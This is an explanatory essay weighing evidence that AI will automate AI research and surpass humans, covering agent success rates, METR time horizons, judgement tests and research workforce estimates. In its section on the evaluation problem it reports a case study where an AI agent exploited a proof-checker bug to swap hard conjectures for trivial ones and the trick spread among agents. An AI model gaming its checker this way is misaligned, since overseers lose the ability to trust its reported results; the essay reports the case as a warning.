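OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

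These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers delegated, so they do not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. The company also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks suit the agents, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they began delegating harder tasks of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement.

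OpenAI explained in September that it had used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded, and had excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method before comparing March with October. Excluding uncertain cases could matter a good deal, since research tasks with no clear outcome are often the ones that need the most judgement.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models. AI is therefore not always better at coding than at other work. Code for serving models may be hard partly because it has to work inside a large existing system.

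A researcher who can notice mistakes is much more useful than one who can't. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an AI completes each with a probability of 46%, independently of the rest. It will complete the whole project about once in 2,400 attempts. If it can always tell when a step has failed, and can try each step up to five times, its chance of completing any one step rises to 95% and its chance of completing the project rises to 62%, even though each try still has only a 46% chance of success. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an AI that fails once will often fail again for the same reason.

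At OpenAI, people still provide much of this checking. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, although that is weak evidence, because an important decision can take one sentence. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That is a large share, but if agents could do the whole job, researchers would presumably have offered nearly everyone. OpenAI's own summary, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), is that "humans are still central to AI development".

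Anthropic's figure covers a broader range of work. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reports that AI completed 26% of research and development autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The increase is large but hard to extrapolate, because AI probably took over the easiest work first. The share also depends on what counts as high-level supervision, since someone who gives only brief instructions at the start of a project may still have made the only important decision.

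In one example of what AI can do within such limits, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

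The agents did much more than carry out instructions, and they did it cheaply. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents always had a measure of their progress. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and much of an AI researcher's job is finding out which results will hold at a larger scale.

When the goal is narrower still, AI is already superhuman. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

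### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of AI's progress at long tasks is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, where they timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, to estimate a model's horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs.

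By this method, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It puts the longest horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

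A horizon of 27 hours means that a model fails half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours, and the figure applies only to the kinds of task in METR's collection. It does not mean that the model can replace a person for 27 hours. The hours measure the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish one much faster than a person would.

Equal multiples of task length don't add equal difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

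Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR had treated the human completion times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in them changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The problem may be worse for the newest tasks, since *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of their human times are estimates.

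The biggest doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. On METR's tasks, the best public models succeed half the time when the task takes humans 27 hours. At OpenAI, agents succeed slightly less than half the time on work of two to four hours. The two horizons differ by a factor of about ten, though the models and methods also differ.

The gap is even wider when the required success rate rises to 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports that the internal horizons were only 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

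Part of the reason is probably that a test task includes everything needed to solve it and has a clear check at the end, while a colleague's request often depends on things nobody wrote down. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, though this may be because researchers delegated harder work as the agents improved. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use METR's horizons as a direct measure of how much research AI can do. It is weaker evidence that progress on real research is slow, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

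### Can AI judge what is worth doing?

Anthropic tried to test research judgement directly. It looked through real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64%.

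This does not mean that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The company chose moments when the human had gone wrong, and says that the comparison is not like for like. In about 46 of the 129 cases, the model failed to beat a choice that had turned out to be a detour. Nobody tried the models' suggestions, and the judge, a Claude model, may favour answers like its own. With 129 cases, the margin of error on the 64% is about eight points either way. The improvement since November is more informative than the 64% itself, because the models were all tested on the same difficult moments.

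METR has added some tasks that call for judgement, and AI models do less well on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so this failure is directly relevant to the premise. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, whereas a year earlier it rated every model "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how quickly models are improving at them.

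A study from the summer of 2026, which Salvaggio describes, came closer to testing the whole job. It used research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. AI agents had to design a study to answer each question, carry it out and assess the results, without seeing the paper. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the work. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They did not use feedback well and carried on with approaches that were obviously not working.

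In the NeurIPS study, humans had already chosen the questions, so the agents did not have to do the part of research that Anthropic considers hardest. They still had to decide what would count as evidence, and they kept going when they should have given up. Agents did very well in Anthropic's safety project, where they had a score that showed whether an idea was working.

The evidence about judgement is mixed, and an AI can evidently be better than experts at some research tasks and worse at others. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

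### Is the remaining human work disappearing?

Anthropic, defending the argument, replies that the human role is narrowing at every stage of development. It suggests that AI may acquire research taste as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions while Claude does everything else, so each person would steer far more research than before.

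That argument supports the modest conclusion well, but it does not establish full automation. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. How much a small remainder of human work slows everything else depends on how long that work takes. Even if the human share falls from 50% to 5%, that 5% may include the decisions the rest of the work depends on.

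Judgement might also improve more slowly than coding, because reinforcement learning works best with a verifiable reward and it may take months to discover whether a research direction was good. Laboratories have large records of past projects and their outcomes, which could help. Anthropic's comparison of next steps used such records to test its models, and a company could use similar records to train them. It is unclear whether models would learn judgement from this or only which ideas had worked in the past.

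People who expect full automation of AI research soon disagree about when it will happen. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% or greater chance that AI research could proceed with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicting in November that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was "a couple of months away".

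As of December 2026, no published evidence shows an AI that meets the first premise. The trends make Clark's date believable, although a forecast based on them has to assume that AI's judgement will improve the way its coding has. Patel's date is much harder to believe. The laboratories have unreleased models stronger than the public ones METR tested, but for Patel to be right, AI would still have to go from designing no evaluations that METR's staff found useful to matching the world's best researchers by early 2027.

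## Does an AI that reaches human level go on to surpass it?

Even if developers build a human-level AI researcher, the strong conclusion depends on the second premise, that the methods that took AI to this level will take it further. If they don't, a laboratory could have a million competent AI researchers, and progress might well speed up for a time, but none of those researchers would be better than the best people in the field.

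The premise combines two claims. The first is that AI will surpass the best humans, even if only slightly. The second is that it will far surpass them at more than a few kinds of task. There is much better evidence for the first.

### Why the human level might be nothing special

Nobody knows of a barrier at the top of the human range. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the difficulty of building intelligence should rise steeply just above the human level, though in principle it could. Human brains are badly suited to much of what people now do with them. We play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot predators, and most of us can't multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads.

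Human brains also seem to vary little in design. John von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an average person, apparently without a brain twice the size. If such small differences separate geniuses from ordinary people, a developer who can build an AI as capable as an ordinary person may need only small changes to make it as capable as a genius. It would be a strange coincidence if further changes stopped working exactly at genius level.

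Most of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and its overall anatomy is much the same, yet humans have been to the Moon. Our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each advance in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. He admits that these species are arbitrary milestones, but brain size also grew at a steady or slightly rising rate over the whole period.

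His second argument is based on the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19%, the saved energy could go to more thinking or to something else, such as fighting disease. Had extra thinking been of little use to our ancestors, such mutations would have led to smaller brains. Instead, their brains grew while, he believes, the "algorithms" in them were improving, so better algorithms must have made a bigger brain more worthwhile. This counts against the theory that every gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware than the last.

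Evolution is also a very inefficient way to improve a design. A mutation that gives its carrier a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and in a population of half a million, spreading takes about 875 generations. Human engineers can plan several steps ahead, so Yudkowsky expects each step to be no harder for them than it was for evolution, despite evolution's head start of many millions of years.

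The obvious objection is that people got to the Moon because there were many of them and they could talk, not because each of them was so much cleverer than a chimpanzee. Once a species can pass on what it learns, every generation starts where the last one stopped. A species can gain that ability only once, and an AI trained on human writing has already benefited from humans gaining it.

Yudkowsky takes this seriously, but replies that we may be only just over the threshold, since people can't copy a skill from one head to another or make a thousand Einsteins. The printing press brought large gains thousands of years after writing, which would be odd if the first step had already delivered nearly everything. This is a good reply to the claim that no gains remain. But gains from sharing knowledge come from having many minds that cooperate well, so they support the third premise, about copies,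 more than the second.

Even if the evolutionary story is right, it is hard to apply to a laboratory. Fossils show what millions of years of selection did to brains, but nobody knows how to convert that into the progress a laboratory would make with another thousand chips or another year of experiments. The fossil record also stops at humans, so it can only show that returns did not fall off before human-level intelligence.

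Unlike evolution, AI developers trained their models on text that people had written. Models trained this way may stall at or near the human level because they run out of people to learn from, a barrier that apes never faced.

### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

Games offer more direct evidence, because AI has already passed through the whole human range in several of them. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of AI progress, reports that computers took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner at chess to better than any human (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Go took more than 30 years on the same measure (AI Impacts, 2020). AI crossed the human range much faster on ImageNet, a well-known test of labelling photographs. It took over 14 years to match an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one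 (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

Progress continued past the top of the human range in all of these cases. Chess programs improved for about another 11 years before reaching the highest level on record in 2020. This history supports the claim that the best human performance is not a natural limit.

Chess gives much less support to the idea that the human range is narrow. Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest a person has reached. In a game between two players with those ratings, the odds would be about 160,000 to 1. Computers took half a century to get from the lower level to the higher one, even though the difference between the two players' brains may be tiny.

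The times differ so much partly because the ranges of human skill differ. In the photograph test, the program or person gets five guesses at what an image shows. A trained human has studied the categories, but nobody spends a lifetime getting good at the test. The chess range runs from a beginner to the best player in history.

Image recognition also crossed the range of human performance during a change of method. In the first two years of the annual ImageNet competition, 2010 and 2011, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. No other team got below 25% that year.

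The third reason is how fast the inputs were growing. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for the past six decades, or roughly 400 million over 49 years. It also estimates that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and better algorithms, now grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 400 million takes less than nine years. The comparison is rough, because chess programs also benefited from better algorithms and bigger budgets. But it suggests that the 49 years reflect the pace of computing in the twentieth century as much as anything about chess.

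Lists of how long AI took to cross the human range also have a selection effect, because they can only include tasks where AI has crossed it. Those tasks tend to have a clear score, which may be part of why AI got across.

### Imitation and checkable success

During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate people by predicting text they wrote, and it is rewarded for matching even their mistakes. Suppose researchers who test whether a model learns more when the hardest documents come last usually forget to check whether the comparison text was unusually hard too. A model that predicts their next step perfectly will also forget the check, because training counts any departure from what they wrote as an error, even if it is an improvement.

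Imitation can still take a model past any one person. No human has read everything the model has, and someone who combined a chip designer's knowledge with a statistician's might see things that both had missed. People also write down results they could never have worked out in their heads, such as the outcome of an experiment, and a model that learns to predict those results learns about the world as well as about the writers. But as the model improves, fewer human examples are better than what it would have produced anyway. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that even a perfect imitator of human text would inherit human concepts, and would probably not get beyond them without outside evidence. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, and the paper recommends commercial marketplaces as a source of such evidence, but its point about imitation doesn't depend on that.

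A model can get outside evidence by trying things and finding out whether they worked. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, shows how far this can lead. For each position, its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search program then used these suggestions to explore several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusted the network to suggest the move the search had found and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated.

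DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, shows that playing like the best humans can differ from playing well. The researchers trained a similar network on the games of human experts. It remained better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea to language models. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts. A computer can pick out the one success, and training makes whatever led to it more likely. Once the model succeeds half the time, developers can move on to harder problems that it now solves once in a hundred attempts. Nobody has to know how to solve the problems, as long as the computer can recognise a solution. The model does have to succeed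 occasionally at the start, because otherwise training has nothing to strengthen.

Mathematics suits this method almost as well as Go does. In a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof, even one that no person could have found. In 2026 AI went past what the best mathematicians had managed. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Another, from OpenAI, shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

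The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is written in Lean, so its correctness is not in doubt. Neither result shows that AI can do everything a mathematician does, because people had posed both problems long before an AI solved them.

Imitation alone can't explain either result, because nobody had a proof for the AI to copy. A sceptic could still say that the AI only tried far more things than any person could, so that it was superhuman in speed but no better in its ideas, and that may be partly true. Genewein and colleagues also point to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use a language model to guide a search through possible programs and have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms. So for tasks with a reliable checker, there is now little doubt about the first half of the premise.

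### What happens when feedback is slow

Predicting world events provides slower and weaker feedback than playing Go. A Go program can finish a game in seconds and get the result immediately. A forecaster who gives an event in March a 70% chance has to wait until March, and even then learns very little from the outcome, because events correctly given a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

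It is hard to become an expert when feedback is slow or missing. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research showing that weather forecasters and chess masters develop real skill, while intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists mostly don't, even after years of practice. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never find out whether the answer was right.

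If AI forecasters matched the best professionals, the result could be explained in two ways. The AI might have learned whatever human forecasters can teach it, and would now improve slowly. Or it might be passing through the human range on its way up, as chess programs did, and happen to have been measured when it was level with the professionals. Only later results could show which explanation is right, and forecasting results can take months to arrive.

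Forecasting ability may also have a limit, but Sotala points out that people aren't necessarily near it. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts, perhaps because the events were too chaotic for anyone to predict. But in a later tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. Before that tournament, one might have thought that the other participants were already at the limit.

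AI research includes both kinds of task. Making a training program run faster is like Go because a computer can time the result, and AI is already far better than people at it. Deciding which research direction is worth a year of work is more like forecasting. Training on past projects would shorten the wait for results, but those projects cover only the directions people chose.

### From the median human to superintelligence

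Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might get from human level to far beyond it. Much depends on what they mean by these terms. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system about as capable as the *median* human on most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, has to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. As a rough standard, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The date prevents the experts from winning by building an ASI themselves.)

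The median human could not do the work of an AI researcher. An AI could therefore count as AGI by this definition and still not satisfy the first premise, although the paper expects the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as current models already are. A human-level AI researcher would fall in the wide gap between the paper's two levels, as would an AI as good as a human expert in every field.

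The paper describes four ways to cross this distance, which could all happen at once. The first is to keep scaling up models, data and compute. Scaling has worked well so far, but nobody can say exactly which new abilities the next increase will bring. The second is a new paradigm, such as a completely different architecture, which is nearly impossible to forecast. The third is for many AGIs to organise themselves into something more capable than any one of them, as people do in companies and research institutes. The fourth is recursive improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI.

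Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will plateau around human level, at least if we count what many AIs can do together. That qualification matters because part of their confidence comes from how many AIs there could be and how fast they could work, which could produce superhuman results even if no single AI ever had a better idea than a person.

They also list seven frictions that might slow or stop the process, along with things that might counteract each one.

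| Friction | How it could hold AI back | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data runs out | Simulations, practice and data that AI generates |
| Cost | Money, chips or energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient methods |
| Limits of neural networks | Today's approach can't reach general intelligence | New methods, which AI may help to find |
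| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers, better choice of experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | AI can't form concepts that people don't already have | Learning from direct contact with the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Tests that AI creates, open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

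The paper treats the importance of every friction as an open question, but some matter more than others for the second premise. High costs, harder research or a political decision could stop AI at any level, with no particular reason to stop at human level. The data wall, the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem come from AI's dependence on human writing, human concepts and human judges, so if one of them can't be overcome, AI might well stop near human level.

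The abstraction barrier is the most philosophical of the three. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because something has to experience the physical world and connect it to symbols. In the paper's thought experiment, a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but the only science in that text predates Newton. The model seems very unlikely to ever arrive at general relativity.

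That is surely true, but it would also be true of a person. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and they had new instruments and experiments to help them. The example shows that a thinker needs new evidence, which is hard to get from a library alone, but it doesn't show that AI has a special inability to form concepts. The new mathematical constructions that AI has found are some evidence against the barrier, but they aren't decisive, because new ideas in mathematics don't have to be tested against the physical world.

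The evaluation problem seems more serious, and it affects even tasks where a computer checks the answers. Training pushes a model towards whatever the checker accepts, so a capable enough model may find the checker's mistakes before it finds the solution. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures for a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

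People could see what had gone wrong in this case because the replacement problems were trivial. A similar failure would be much harder to notice if the task were to design a better AI and nobody could tell a brilliant design from one that merely scored well. A laboratory that can't measure whether its newest model is generally more capable doesn't know which changes to keep.

### Narrow and broad abilities

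AI could therefore improve quickly wherever a computer can check the results and slowly elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a mathematical model that distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The paper acknowledges that this split is a simplification, because narrow progress would probably also cover much of mathematics and coding.

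In their model, the feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. Better algorithms improve AI's narrow abilities, which lead to better algorithms. Progress in algorithmic efficiency keeps speeding up if

direct effect of efficiency on new discoveries + (effect of efficiency on narrow ability × effect of narrow ability on new discoveries) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The condition does not require broad ability, so the loop would continue even if the AI were hopeless at running a business or judging a political risk.

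Whether broad ability speeds up too depends on how much it gains from better algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks over time. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows 15% faster after each doubling, and each doubling raises broad ability by a percentage about 19% smaller than the previous one did. Broad ability then grows about 7% more slowly after each doubling, even though the algorithms are improving faster and faster. If the first doubling made AI 10% better at broad tasks, no number of further doublings would make it more than about 65% better than it was at the start.

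These numbers are invented. The paper's best guess is that the amount passed on has been roughly constant so far, but that guess relies on a general index of AI capabilities. Such indexes are made up of benchmarks, which may miss the abilities that are hard to test.

The narrow loop could also stall on its own. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of AI development that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. Some of the easy parts have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency. They predict "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until the parts it can't improve limit overall progress.

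They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones in the near term. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems and find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. But they also describe how narrow progress could spread. An AI that is only trying to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while people use it. This would help with tasks that offer little feedback, because the algorithm could learn enough from the few cases available.

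This is probably the best reason to think that an AI with superhuman ability at AI research would become superhuman more generally. But it is speculative, because the discovery has to exist and an AI trained on checkable tasks has to be able to find it. The history of chess doesn't support the idea, since half a century of better chess programs did not produce one that could do anything else.

### Intelligence has no agreed unit

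The strong conclusion is that AI will get *far* above human ability, but it is hard to define "far". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) identifies two problems. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is. Most tests measure how many tasks a system can do, but Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new ones. A model that has practised a billion problems may be more intelligent than a child on the first view, but may well be less intelligent on the second.

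The other problem is that even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, we would still not know by how much. In chess, for example, computers crossed the human range at an average of about 42 Elo points a year, which looks like slow and steady progress. Elo is a logarithmic scale, however, and the same programs' odds of winning against a fixed opponent grew by an average of 28% a year, which is exponential growth. Ord sees no obvious reason to call one description right and the other wrong.

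The choice of measure can even create what looks like an explosion. If an AI's accuracy on its tasks rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, each gain is smaller than the last, but the average number of tasks between failures grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the AI became perfect, that number would be infinite. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is roughly this kind of measure. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be completely reliable at the sort of task in METR's collection, but it might still be less creative than a person, or much slower to learn something new.

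Ord makes the same point about algorithmic efficiency and effective compute, which most models of an intelligence explosion track. He says it isn't clear that current methods would succeed, even with unlimited compute, at tasks where a computer can't rate the results. A graph of effective compute could go almost straight up while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

We can still meaningfully say that AI has surpassed us. We know without a unit of measurement that AlphaGo Zero is better than any human at Go, because it would win. Saying how far ahead it is requires a measure, and the most useful one may be human effort. Genewein and colleagues use this measure when they define superintelligence by what tens of thousands of experts could achieve in ten years. It is imprecise, but it compares AI with something people understand, and it can in principle be applied to messy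 problems as well as mathematical ones.

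## How much do faster thinking and more copies speed up research?

The third premise is that faster thinking and extra copies produce more research. The usual evidence is how large the workforce could be, but a large workforce is only useful if its members can find different things to do.

### How many AI researchers could one company run?

Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They divide the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the company's models could generate in a day by the number a researcher's day of work would take. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one working day.

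10 trillion tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

They assume the figure for tokens per researcher-day could be ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), in which Denain, Ho and Sevilla counted AI workers of every kind. They estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on its chips and the number of messages ChatGPT sends. Converting that output into human workers was harder, and they used two approaches. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two approaches gave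 a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The estimate makes three assumptions. The first is that tokens measure work. A model can write 500,000 tokens on a day-long task and fail it, but those tokens still count as a researcher-day in the estimate.

The estimate of 20 million also assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models. If it needed a hundred times as much, the number would fall to 200,000. That is still 20 times the total number of employees at frontier laboratories, which Denain, Ho and Sevilla put at around 10,000, and many of those aren't researchers. The AI workforce would be larger than that total unless the estimate were at least 2,000 times too high. The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw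 computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

The last assumption, that the compute is available for research, is false today. OpenAI's customers use most of those tokens, so employing all 20 million researchers would mean more or less closing ChatGPT. The company could take chips from its experiments instead, but that would leave the new researchers with less compute for experiments. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, a leading company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. OpenAI used about 44% of its compute to run models in 2025. If that share supports 20 million researchers, 6% would support about 2.7 million.

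It is fairly safe to say that AI researchers could greatly outnumber human ones, though the exact number is little more than a guess.

### One fast researcher or ten ordinary ones

The 20 million is a number of researcher-days of work per day. It could come from 20 million copies thinking at human speed, or 400,000 copies thinking fifty times as fast. AI 2027 forecasts about a million copies running at fifty times human speed by the end of 2027.

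Faster thinking and more copies have different effects because some work has to happen in order. Suppose a project has ten steps, each step takes a person one day, and each needs the result of the one before. One person finishes in ten days, and a researcher ten times as fast finishes in one. Ten researchers working at ordinary speed still need ten days, because only one of them can work at a time.

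Copies are much more useful when nobody knows how to do a step. Suppose each step has ten possible approaches, only one of which works, and each approach takes a day to try. A single researcher needs 5.5 days per step on average, whereas ten researchers can try all ten approaches at once and finish the step in one day.

| | One known approach per step | Ten possible approaches per step |
|---|---|---|
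| One researcher | 10 days | 55 days on average |
| One researcher, ten times as fast | 1 day | 5.5 days on average |
| Ten researchers | 10 days | 10 days |
| A hundred researchers | 10 days | 10 days |

In the second column, ten researchers do nearly as well as one very fast researcher, but adding ninety more brings no further gain. A researcher a hundred times as fast would finish in about half a day.

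*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies the same idea to computation. Some problems, such as predicting how certain physical systems will develop, are inherently serial because each state depends on the one before. There is a hard limit to how much parallel work can help with these problems.

Faster thinking can speed up research only so far, because it doesn't make experiments finish sooner. But for the thinking itself, multiplying researchers' speed helps at least as much as multiplying their number by the same factor, since one researcher who is ten times as fast can do ten people's tasks one after another.

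### Duplicated work and coordination

A second identical research team may only repeat the first team's discoveries, whereas a second identical car factory doubles the number of cars a company makes. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two copies of a paper describing the same algorithm are no more valuable than one.

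Suppose a laboratory has a hundred equally promising experiments to run and a hundred AI researchers, each of whom picks one at random. On average they will cover only 63 of the experiments, and 37 researchers will repeat someone else's work. If the researchers are copies with identical taste, they might all pick the same experiment.

A manager could assign one experiment to each researcher, but coordination takes work too. According to Brooks's law, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) states it, the communication burden grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand people form almost 500,000. Organisations deal with this by restricting who talks to whom, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes a similar structure for AI agents.

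Economists often summarise these losses with an exponent. If the exponent is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their combined output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000.

The number of AI researchers is very uncertain, but the exponent matters more. Going from 4,000 researchers to 20 million is a 5,000-fold increase, which would multiply output by almost 400 with an exponent of 0.7, but by only 13 with an exponent of 0.3. At 0.3, cutting the 20 million to 2 million would only halve output. Nobody has measured the exponent for workforces of this size.

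### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell argues that even a low exponent is too optimistic when the workforce gets large enough. A fixed exponent implies that adding enough researchers can raise output to any level. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

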